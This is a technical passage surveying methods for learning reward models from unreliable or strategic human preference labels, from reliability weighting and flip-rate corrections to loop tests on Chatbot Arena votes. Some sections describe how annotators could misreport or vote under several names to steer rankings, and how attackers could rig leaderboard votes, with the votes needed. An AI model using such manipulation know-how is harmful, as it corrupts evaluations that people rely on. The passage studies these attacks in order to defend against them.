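Someone who gave the opposite answer to all three questions would get a reliability of −0.43. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the first annotator's reliability would be 0.71, because the prior matters less. In the next reward update, a label from someone with $\beta=0.43$ has 0.19 times the weight of one from someone with $\beta=1$, since the weight depends on $\beta^2$. The update also reverses labels from annotators with negative reliability.

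Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and that each round ends close to the best available solution. The second result holds only if all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which keeps every choice probability between 45% and 55%. The number of comparisons required also grows with the number of annotators times the number of options. In their larger dataset that product is 37 million, but there are only about 250,000 comparisons, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

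### Why the labels cannot settle the sign

Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves each product $\beta_s(r_a-r_b)$ unchanged. For example, if nine annotators have a reliability of 1 and one has −1, the labels are equally likely under the opposite ranking with nine annotators at −1 and one at 1. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity, with $q_s$ becoming $1-q_s$, and more labels cannot resolve it in either model.

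A few pairs with known answers can show whether the learned reward is reversed. If the right version of the reward orders 80% of such pairs correctly, the reversed version orders only 20% correctly. With 11 independent pairs, choosing the version that gets more of them right would be wrong about 1% of the time. This takes far less work than testing every annotator on known answers, because the developer has to answer only one yes-or-no question for the whole dataset.

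The other approach is to assume an honest majority. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural reward function together with a positive or negative trust value for each annotator. Training starts with all rewards at exactly 0 and equal trust in everyone, so the first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and the larger group of annotators determines its direction. Later steps raise trust in annotators who agree with that direction and lower it for those who don't.

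In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who reversed the answers, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it never did. Starting from large random rewards gave the right direction in 36% of runs with the reliable majority and 62.5% with the reversed majority, because the random start set the direction before the labels could. In tests of every mixture of ten annotators, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and annotators who clicked at random made little difference. The researchers describe this as a "majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

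Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine everything except the sign, scale and zero point, but their proof requires chains of annotators who have judged some of the same pairs. Many language datasets give each pair to only one person. A shared neural network still connects these people's labels, because fitting one person's choices also changes the predictions for everyone else's. Hosseini and colleagues offer this as a reason training can work, but they don't prove that it will.

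### When weighting annotators helps

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two sets of human comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 when half of them are.

| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
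|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.575 | 0.341 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.579 | 0.378 |
| BoRaEM | 0.580 | 0.370 |

On the face data, BoRaEM raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 79.0% to 79.2%. On the smaller reading dataset, it raised the share from 68.0% to 69.6%, and Crowd-BT did slightly better than BoRaEM. An earlier method by Jin and colleagues, which fits the multiplier formula by gradient descent, scored almost the same as BoRaEM on both datasets. BoRaEM's main advantage over that method was speed: it took 7 seconds on the face data instead of 83.

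The publishers of the face data had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences, which helps explain the small gain. To see why, suppose $n$ annotators judge a close pair, and count each label as +1 or −1. The average label from annotator $s$ is proportional to $\beta_s$, while its variance is about 1. With equal weights, the strength of the evidence is proportional to $n\,\bar\beta^2$, where $\bar\beta$ is the average reliability. With the best weights, which are proportional to $\beta_s$, it is proportional to $n$ times the average of $\beta_s^2$. Weighting therefore multiplies the effective number of labels by

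$$\frac{\overline{\beta^2}}{\bar\beta^2}=1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\beta)}{\bar\beta^2}.$$

If screening leaves annotators with an average reliability of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, weighting their labels perfectly helps only as much as collecting 9% more labels. If 44% of annotators click at random and the rest have a reliability of 1, it helps as much as collecting 79% more. If the 44% reverse their answers instead, the honest and reversed labels nearly cancel, and perfect weighting helps as much as collecting about 69 times as many labels.

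The spam experiments fit this pattern. Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who clicked at random, favoured one side of the screen or reversed their answers, until spammers made up 44% of all workers. BoRaEM and Jin and colleagues' method held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while ordinary Bradley–Terry became much less accurate. Each spammer behaved consistently and gave about as many labels as a real worker, so the methods had plenty of evidence to identify them. Annotators who misreport on purpose could be harder to detect.

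Estimating annotators' reliabilities can also make the reward worse. In simulations with 500 annotators, none of whom reversed their answers, ordinary Bradley–Terry did better when comparisons were scarce. With 2,000 comparisons, each annotator gave only four labels on average, which is too few to distinguish an unreliable annotator from a reliable one who happened to make mistakes.

A single reliability score per person also ignores differences between questions, since someone may judge recipes well and tax advice badly. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match that person's real preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy.

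### Undoing a known flip rate

Many datasets don't show who gave which label, but a developer who knows the overall flip rate $e$ can still correct for it. Let $\Delta$ be the fitted reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The ordinary loss is $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. We want a new loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label:

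$$(1-e)\,\hat\ell(\Delta)+e\,\hat\ell(-\Delta)=\ell(\Delta),$$
$$(1-e)\,\hat\ell(-\Delta)+e\,\hat\ell(\Delta)=\ell(-\Delta).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-e$, the second by $e$, and subtracting gives

$$\hat\ell(\Delta)=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta)-e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}=\ell(\Delta)-\frac{e}{1-2e}\,\Delta .$$

The last step uses $\ell(-\Delta)=\ell(\Delta)+\Delta$. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this loss to DPO. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it withstood noisy labels better than ordinary DPO. Their bound on the remaining error grows as $1/(1-2e)$, so extra labels are still needed even though the correction removes the distortion.

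A developer can instead include label flips in the predicted probability. If $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, the chance of the recorded label is $(1-e)p+e(1-p)$, and the loss is its negative logarithm. Both losses have the right minimum with unlimited data, but they weight individual labels very differently. The table shows how strongly one label pulls on the reward gap when the network predicts a gap of 4 and the flip rate is 20%.

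| Label | Ordinary loss | Averaging correction | Probability correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the network | 0.018 | 0.351 | 0.013 |
| Contradicts the network | 0.982 | 1.315 | 0.050 |

The averaging correction increases every label's effect on training by the same amount, so that these effects balance when 20% of labels are flipped. The probability correction gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a confident prediction, because that label was probably flipped. This makes training steadier but makes the network's early mistakes harder to undo.

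The averaging correction has another weakness when each response appears in only one comparison. Its extra term keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so a flexible network can lower the loss without limit by widening the gap on every training pair. Stopping after one pass through the data reduces this risk.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Suppose the true gap is 2 and the true flip rate is 10%, so 80.5% of the recorded labels favour the better response. Either correction then gives a fitted gap that depends on the rate the developer assumes:

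| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.42 |
| 5% | 1.65 |
| 10% | 2.00 |
| 15% | 2.67 |
| 20% | no finite value |

Assuming too low an error rate leaves some of the shrinkage in the reward gap uncorrected, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates the gap. At an assumed rate of 20%, the labels are more one-sided than the model allows for any finite gap, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. Guessing low is therefore safer. A developer can estimate the rate by mixing in pairs with obvious answers. If annotators get about 10% of 400 such labels wrong, the standard error of the estimate is 1.5 percentage points. Mistakes on obvious pairs also distort the fitted gaps most.

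A single error rate may not describe the label noise correctly. Xu and colleagues also tested the averaging correction on HH Golden, where it raised accuracy from 83.5% to 87.8% with 20% of labels flipped but lowered it from 58.6% to 56.8% with 40% flipped. Their simulation reversed every label on some kinds of pairs and none on others, and a correction that assumes the same error rate for every pair can't restore the reversed labels.

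### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues' own method replaces $e$ with a prediction for each pair. A small logistic model estimates the flip rate from the responses' lengths, their predictability to the language model, and the size of the implied reward gap. Training alternates between the logistic model and the language model, using the probability correction. When the estimated flip rate exceeds 50%, the correction reverses the label.

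With 40% of labels flipped, the method reached 98.8% accuracy on HH Golden, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback it reached 70.8%, compared with 51.9%. In these tests the flip model used only length features. The simulated flips followed length closely, and the predicted flip rates had a 0.94 correlation with the true rates. Mistakes by real annotators may be much harder to predict.

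The sign problem also recurs separately for each kind of pair, because replacing $p$ by $1-p$ and $e$ by $1-e$ leaves $(1-e)p+e(1-p)$ unchanged. If annotators choose the less detailed of two long answers, this could reflect a real preference or flipped labels on long answers. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns correctly if the flip model is accurate, and that the flip model learns quickly if the language model is accurate. Neither proof shows how to get the first accurate model. In practice, they train the flip model on the language model's early predictions, relying on networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. Without this warm-up, accuracy in one test fell from 98.6% to 85.0%.

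### Filtering labels that disagree with similar examples

Pan and colleagues discard labels that look inconsistent instead of correcting them. Their method works with ratings of single responses, not comparisons. It represents each response as a point, with similar texts close together. It then uses optimal transport to pair points that have the recorded ratings with points that have the reward model's predictions, keeping the total mismatch as small as possible. The mismatch of a pair is larger if the texts differ or if the rating and prediction disagree. The method pairs only a share $\kappa$ of the data, so it drops the cases with the largest mismatch and trains on the rest. For example, if several nearly identical apologies have good ratings and one has a bad rating, the method will probably drop the bad one.

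After flipping some of the training labels, the researchers measured squared error against unaltered test labels. On HelpSteer, filtering lowered the error from 0.083 to 0.063, compared with 0.066 for the best competing method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, filtering lowered it from 0.089 to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best competing method. Language models trained on the filtered rewards also scored slightly higher on safety tests.

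The best value of $\kappa$ was about one minus the flip rate, so this method also needs a good estimate of that rate. If $\kappa$ is too high, errors stay in the training data, and if it is too low, the method discards correct labels, starting with the unusual ones. For HH-RLHF, the method would drop 39% of the labels under the researchers' own noise estimate, but far fewer under Wu's estimate of 10–15%. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern, because similar responses then have similar errors.

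### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

A shared bias is easier to remove if trusted reviewers relabel a random sample. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. Reviewers relabel 500 of these and choose the longer response in 58%, while the original annotators had chosen it in 72% of the same 500. The corrected estimate for the whole dataset is $70+(58-72)=56\%$. This correction works whatever caused the bias, and the developer doesn't need to know a flip rate. But the sample must be random, and the reviewers must apply the intended preference.

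The same correction works for training, with gradients in place of percentages. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out that its precision depends on the number of trusted labels, $n$. Even with unlimited cheap labels, the variance can't fall below $S/n$, where $S$ is the part of the trusted labels' variance that the cheap ones can't predict. They therefore apply only a fraction $a$ of the correction. This leaves some bias but reduces the variance. If $B$ is the size of the cheap labels' bias and cheap labels are unlimited, the best fraction is

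$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}.$$

With $B^2=0.01$, $S=1$ and $n=100$ trusted labels, applying half the correction is best and cuts the expected squared error from 0.01 to 0.005. With 10,000 trusted labels, the best fraction rises to 0.99. The algorithm adjusts the fraction during training.

Frankel and colleagues tested this on a public preference dataset, treating 5% of its labels as trusted and using smaller reward models to label the rest. With one model whose labels matched the human labels 82% of the time, accuracy was 66% using the trusted labels alone, 71% using all labels pooled, 72% with the full correction and 76% with the partial correction. The partial correction also raised accuracy from 66% to 71% when the remaining labels came from an untrained model, which matched the human labels only half the time. That gain is very unlikely to have come from information in the untrained model's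 labels, so part of the improvement with other models may also have another cause.

### When a minority looks like error

All these methods can mistake disagreement for unreliability. For example, the experts and beginners who compared three scientific explanations ranked them in opposite orders. Experts gave the technical, in-between and simple explanations rewards of 6, 4 and 1, while beginners gave them 3, 4 and 9. If 52% of the annotators are experts and every pair appears equally often, unlimited data give the results below, where both fits set the simple explanation's reward to 0 and the reliability model sets the experts' reliability to 1.

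| Explanation | Average reward | Ordinary fit | Reliability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 4.56 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| In between | 4.00 | −0.10 | 3.7 |
| Simple | 4.84 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from equal reliability for everyone, the reliability model assigns beginners a reliability of about −0.95. It treats their choices as the reverse of what the experts want, so each beginner's choice of the simple explanation counts against it. The simple explanation therefore ranks last by a wide margin, even though it has the highest average reward. The ordinary fit also ranks the technical explanation first, but gives all three explanations nearly equal rewards. With 48% experts instead of 52%, the reliability model would assign beginners a positive reliability and reverse its ranking.

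A developer might well take this for a success, because after labelling one group as reversed, the model predicts both groups' choices much better than the ordinary fit does. Repeat judgements would not reveal the error either, because beginners who know what they want are as consistent as people who have misread the instructions.

The methods for anonymous labels can erase a minority's preferences too. Suppose 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. If the developer assumes that 30% of the labels are flipped, the corrected share for A is $(0.7-0.3)/(1-0.6)=100\%$. Filtering with $\kappa=0.7$ could also discard the minority's labels. A trusted sample avoids this problem if its reviewers reflect the whole population, but not if they all belong to the majority.

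One safeguard is to estimate reliability only from questions with a factual answer. An annotator who spots factual errors but prefers short responses would then keep full weight on questions of style. Another is to limit how far reliability can vary. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, collected ratings from eight clinicians on 57 deliberately ambiguous questions about psychiatric care. They assumed that most differences between the clinicians were legitimate, since some are stricter than others. Their model gives each clinician a multiplier on the reward gap and an offset. The multiplier must stay between 0.5 and 2, so the model can't ignore or reverse anyone's answers. The model always ranked the question writer's preferred answer in the top three of five, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit did not. Removing the limits made little difference in their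 data. If the annotators were a mix of experts and beginners, the limits would rule out a negative reliability, but the model could still give one group a multiplier four times the other's.

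## Guarding against annotators who misreport on purpose

An annotator who wants a particular response to win can lie about a few comparisons and answer the rest honestly. Reliability estimates may miss these lies. Ordinary training also gives annotators a reason to lie, because with balanced comparisons it ranks options by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward misreporting.

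### How two annotators can change the winner

Suppose five annotators each compare every pair of three responses. Three rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, A second and C last. A response earns a point each time an annotator prefers it to another, so A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and B gets 7. The two B supporters can put B ahead by claiming that C is better than A, which lowers A's score to 6.

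| Response | Everyone honest | B supporters rank A last | A supporters also rank B last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 5 |

After the B supporters lie, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. B comes first even though three of the five labels comparing A and B still favour A. The B supporters lied only about A and C, so a developer who rechecked the labels on A and B would find nothing wrong. If the A supporters respond by lying about B and C, A comes first again, but C, which everyone likes least, ranks above B.

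An annotator gains nothing by lying when there are only two options. Most prompts in language datasets have only two responses, so an annotator can gain by lying only by changing how the fitted reward weighs features that many responses share. For example, someone who cares mostly about brevity and slightly about politeness could choose the less polite of two equally long answers to stop politeness from outweighing brevity in the fitted reward.

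The incentive to misreport also depends on how the developer uses the reward. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a system that chooses between two options with the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the one with the higher reward. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people always pick the option they value more, and that the system faces the same mix of comparisons as in training. Under these assumptions, annotators in ordinary anonymous training do best by reporting their preferences honestly.

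In the example, the lie makes such a system choose B over A 58% of the time instead of 40%, but also makes it more likely to choose C over either. If B is worth 2 to its supporters, A 1 and C 0, the lie lowers their average reward from 1.47 to 1.33. Best-of-N sampling restores the incentive to lie because it uses only the top score. People who waver can also gain by exaggerating, for example by always picking a response they would honestly pick 73% of the time.

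### What honesty costs

Learning the average reward instead of the Borda count doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features, which we can call accuracy and humour. The first annotator values only accuracy and the second only humour. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on humour. A has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike humour as much as the second likes it, humour cancels out and B has the higher total. The first annotator's true reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

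Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic annotator can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with $k$ annotators, a method that always makes honesty each annotator's best strategy cannot guarantee more than $1/k$ of the highest achievable average reward, even with unlimited labels. For 100 annotators the guarantee is at most 1%, though this is a worst case and typical losses could be much smaller. The proof uses a result from voting theory that a rule under which no voter can gain by lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

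The paper's own method leaves annotators a small incentive to lie in return for a better result. It fits a separate reward to each annotator and takes the median weight on each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels per annotator, so four times as many labels halve it. The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, and the method requires a record of which labels came from the same person.

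A median resists exaggeration because it does not reflect how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, information about the grant was worth −1 to 80% of customers and +10 to the rest. If one well-off customer reported −1,000, the median would stay at −1. But the average is 1.2, so a developer using the median would wrongly leave the information out. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best average reward as annotators and labels increase. Their proof relies on the median being close to the average, which is not the case in a population this lopsided.

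Wojtowicz and colleagues find a similar loss. Under their conditions, if every annotator labels the same share of each kind of comparison, ordinary training gives people the same expected reward as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. In the worst case, ordinary training achieves almost none of the possible average reward, because a majority with weak preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. They measured the loss on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and it was limited in all four. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt rather than in which side they took.

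A platform can reward honesty more easily when it later learns the right answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who report the probability that one of two statements is right, for example about whether a road is congested. Road sensors later show the answer, and the platform gives more weight to workers who were accurate. If it measures accuracy by squared error, a worker who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%, so the worker can expect to lose future influence by exaggerating.

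Hao and Duan prove that workers do best by reporting honestly under their weighting rule, and that the rule's average shortfall against the most accurate worker shrinks towards zero over time. If the platform instead takes the median report, or estimates reliabilities from the labels alone, the shortfall need not shrink. Their rule requires answers that can be checked, so it can't be used for questions such as whether a joke is funny or an answer is too long. It also assumes that workers want to influence the platform's estimates, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues study people who want to influence what the final system does.

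Payments can reward honesty even when the correct answer is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest pays two annotators when they agree. However, someone who knows they hold a minority view earns more by reporting the majority's, so this scheme could erase the disagreement that a developer wants to measure. Payments also do little to deter misreporting by someone who cares more about the outcome than the money.

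### Voting under several names

If labels are anonymous, an annotator can gain influence without lying, by submitting answers more than once. In the honest version of the example, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If one B supporter submits the same honest answers three times, B wins by 11 to 10. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes the same problem in online auctions, rating systems and elections.

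No sensible way of counting votes stops annotators from gaining by voting more than once. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider rules under which nobody gains by repeating a vote and nobody loses by voting. Together, these requirements mean a second identical vote can never change the result. The result can therefore depend on which rankings people hold, but not on how many people hold each one. If a thousand people prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, the result must be the same as if the numbers were reversed, so the rule can pick a winner only by favouring one option in advance.

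Letting the voting rule use chance helps very little. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) also requires that voters gain nothing by casting several different votes, and shows which rules remain if all options must be treated alike. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if voters disagree. These theorems cover rules that choose a single winner from rankings, but the Bradley–Terry fit also counts labels, so repeated labels shift its rewards too.

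Anonymity also makes it harder to remove false labels. If labels are linked by annotator, a developer who catches someone lying can remove everything that person submitted. If they are anonymous, the developer has to judge each label separately, and a single lie looks just like an honest minority opinion.

### Manipulating public leaderboards

Researchers have studied manipulation most closely on leaderboards where visitors compare two unnamed chatbots. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, using records of about 1.7 million votes. The researchers showed that an attacker could usually recognise a chosen chatbot's answers with more than 95% accuracy.

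In the simulation, moving one of the top five chatbots by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of the eight cases. Moving the fifth-placed chatbot to first took 3,127 votes. The lowest-ranked chatbot studied needed 381 votes to rise four places, partly because it had fewer genuine votes to outweigh.

These figures count only votes on pairs that appeared to include the chosen chatbot. Because the platform picks pairs at random, the attacker would need to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast the 3,127 votes. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes on other pairs also help, for the same reason that labels on A and C changed the contest between A and B. In simulations on a similar set of votes, hundreds of manipulated votes were enough to improve some rankings.

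*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 chatbots. Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes could raise many chatbots by two or three places, and 10,000 could raise one by as many as 20 places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so manipulating a larger leaderboard takes more votes but about the same share of the total. Chatbots rated just below a cluster of similar ratings were the easiest to move.

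Some of the manipulation required no dishonest votes, so checking whether voters are sincere would not detect it. Choosing prompts that suited a chatbot could raise it by up to 15 places, and so could entering copies of other chatbots that it tended to beat. Combining the two methods moved one chatbot up 45 places.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* reports that its researchers told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with the platform's developers on defences. The platform already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote, checks for malicious users and a filter for answers that revealed a chatbot's name. It began adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to tell people from programs. When the study came out in January 2025, the platform knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. All three studies used stored votes, so they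 don't show how many attacks the live defences would stop.

### From leaderboards to reward models

When many chatbots are nearly tied on a leaderboard, a tiny change in ratings can move one of them several places. A similar change in a reward model might have little effect on the system it trains. Attackers can also see how their votes change a public leaderboard, but they usually can't see a developer's reward model. But a leaderboard has thousands of votes on each chatbot, while a reward model may have only a few hundred labels on a rare topic, which makes that topic an easier target.

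The leaderboard studies did not train reward models, and the work on strategic annotators is mainly proofs and simulations. Neither documents annotators who lied to steer a real reward model. Paid annotators may have simpler motives. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work.

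### Comparing the defences

Per-person limits on feedback work only if new accounts are hard to get. If each account could submit 100 prompts, the attack with 206,000 prompts would need 2,060 accounts. Requiring a phone number for each account would make that expensive, but requiring only a free email address would barely slow the attacker down. Limits also don't protect against a large group of real people who agree to vote the same way. Companies that pay their annotators have an advantage because they normally know who those people are.

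Pseudonymous accounts let a developer enforce limits, compare someone's answers across many pairs and, if necessary, remove all of that person's answers. On Arena, a simulated detector caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't interest them, but not those whose other votes followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking exposed the second group too, but it also misleads everyone else. Pseudonyms also need to last, because someone with a bad record can register again if new accounts start with full weight, as they do in Hao and Duan's system.

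Trusted items (comparisons with known answers) catch annotators who click at random or reverse every answer. Shejole and colleagues describe them as the default check on many platforms, although they take up paid time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adapts the idea to ordinary users by showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and treating their choices as evidence of how carefully they judge. A strategic annotator can pass such tests by answering the easy questions correctly and lying only on those that people disagree about, which usually have no known answer.

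Robust aggregation limits what a lie can achieve without identifying the liar. If the developer in the first example labelled each pair with the majority's choice, A would still beat both B and C by three votes to two after the lie and stay first. Other lies can still succeed, and the method needs several labels per pair. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by chatbots that did well overall. This cut the largest gain from adding copies of other chatbots from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8. None of these rules protects against someone with enough accounts to become the majority.

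Random assignment of pairs stops people from concentrating their labels on the comparisons they most want to influence. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 labels includes 500 from honest annotators on a rare topic, split evenly between two kinds of answer, and an attacker provides 1,000 labels. If the attacker can choose the prompts, all 1,000 labels can go to that topic, and the attacker's preferred kind of answer wins 83% of its comparisons. With random assignment, only about five of the attacker's labels concern the topic, and the preferred kind wins 50.5%. The protection weakens if people can skip pairs until they get one they want, so the developer should count skipped pairs towards each person's limit. Random assignment also requires the developer to supply the prompts. Where users write their own, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight,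 though an attacker may find a category that the groups don't capture.

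## Testing whether a single reward can explain the comparisons

The Bradley–Terry fit always returns a reward, even when no reward could explain the labels. Uneven attention, conflicting preferences and lies about a few pairs can all produce such labels. These problems often leave traces that a developer can find without knowing which answers are right.

### Adding up log odds around loops

The most direct test uses the comparison graph, in which each option is a point and a line joins every two options that annotators compared. If one reward explains the choices, the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop. Xing proves the converse too. If the graph is connected and every loop sums to zero, some reward reproduces all the log odds exactly. Sums from real votes are never exactly zero, so a developer has to compare them with what chance would produce:

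1. Estimate the log odds for each compared pair. If option $i$ won $w$ of its $n$ comparisons with $j$, use $\ell_{ij}=\log\frac{w+1/2}{n-w+1/2}$. The added halves keep the result finite when one option won every time.
2. Add up the log odds around the loops. A connected graph with $m$ options and $E$ compared pairs has $E-m+1$ independent loops, and the sums around all other loops follow from these.
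3. Find the rewards whose gaps come closest to the log odds, by minimising $\sum\rho_{ij}\left(\ell_{ij}-(r_i-r_j)\right)^2$, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the pair's share of all comparisons. These gaps are the part that one reward can explain. What is left on each pair, $c_{ij}$, is the cyclic remainder. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced this split.
4. Compute the cyclic share, $\sum\rho_{ij}c_{ij}^2\,/\sum\rho_{ij}\ell_{ij}^2$.
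5. Fit the Bradley–Terry model in the usual way, simulate new votes from it with the same number on each pair, and compute the cyclic share again. A few thousand rounds show how large a share chance alone produces.

In the earlier example of uneven attention, the log odds were 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, which gave a loop sum of 2.0. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting rewards spread this excess evenly over the three pairs.

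| Pair | Log odds | Explained by one reward | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The rewards are 1.33 for B, 1.07 for A and 0 for C, close to the ordinary fit's 1.11 for B and 0.98 for A. The squared remainders add up to 1.33 and the squared log odds to 4.32, so the cyclic share is 31%.

The number of votes determines whether a loop sum of 2.0 is too large to be due to chance. When we simulate 100 votes per pair from the fitted model, the loop sums have a standard deviation of about 0.38, so a sum of 2.0 is much larger than chance would plausibly produce. With 10 votes per pair, the standard deviation is about 1.2, and roughly one simulated dataset in ten has a sum at least 2.0 away from zero.

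### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing ran this test on 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 64 chatbots. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which gives 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. In 2,000 simulated datasets that followed the Bradley–Terry model, the share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the Bradley–Terry fit with one that gives every pair its own probability, gave almost the same p-value (0.007).

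So one score per chatbot cannot fully explain these votes, but it comes very close. Predicting the votes with the fitted probabilities instead of the observed ones raises the log loss by 0.0034 bits per vote. Xing estimates that chance accounts for more than half of this and that the real misfit is about 0.0013 bits, roughly what predicting 52% for an evenly matched pair adds. In the example with A, B and C, the misfit is 0.06 bits, about 45 times as large.

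Uneven attention could have caused the remainder, but so could pooling votes from different people and prompts. The simulation treats votes as independent, so the habits of users who voted many times could raise the share above the simulated level. The platform also decided which pairs had enough votes to include.

Xing compared the share across different kinds of prompt. It was highest for coding (8.1%, with 4.5% expected by chance), lower for creative writing (4.1%, with 2.9% expected), and no higher than chance for mathematics. Xing considers this order consistent with uneven attention, because code is hard to judge. But mathematical answers also take work to check, and even the coding result could be due to chance (p = 0.088). The main result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair (p = 0.046 and 0.008), and weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

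Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in a larger study, *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, which used about 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. They built extra predictors from half the votes and tested whether these improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the model were true, the extra predictors would add nothing beyond chance, but they did help (p = 0.001). The researchers' usual predictors had not helped on this dataset, so the evidence is a little weaker than the p-value suggests.

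Even so, a single running score for each chatbot predicted the next vote slightly better than a separate win rate for each pair (average loss 0.6607 versus 0.6619). With more than a million votes, a test can detect a misfit too small to matter for prediction.

### Most reward-model datasets have no loops

In a typical language dataset, each prompt has two responses and one label. The comparison graph is therefore a set of separate lines with no loops, and the test has nothing to add up. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that the remainder is always zero when a graph has no loops, whatever the annotators prefer. When a graph does have loops, they help only if they pass through the options with inconsistent results.

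Singh and Davidov measured how often such tests succeed, in simulations where each comparison records how much better one option is. One simulation had 30 options, ten comparisons of every pair, and an inconsistency confined to two triangles. A test based on the whole remainder detected the inconsistency 82% of the time, while a standard method from 1940, which counts triangles with cyclic majorities, detected it 8% of the time. In another simulation, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and most had two or three. Testing only the well-covered pairs, where the inconsistency lay, raised the detection rate from 11% to 68%. This supports Xing's decision to leave out pairs with few votes.

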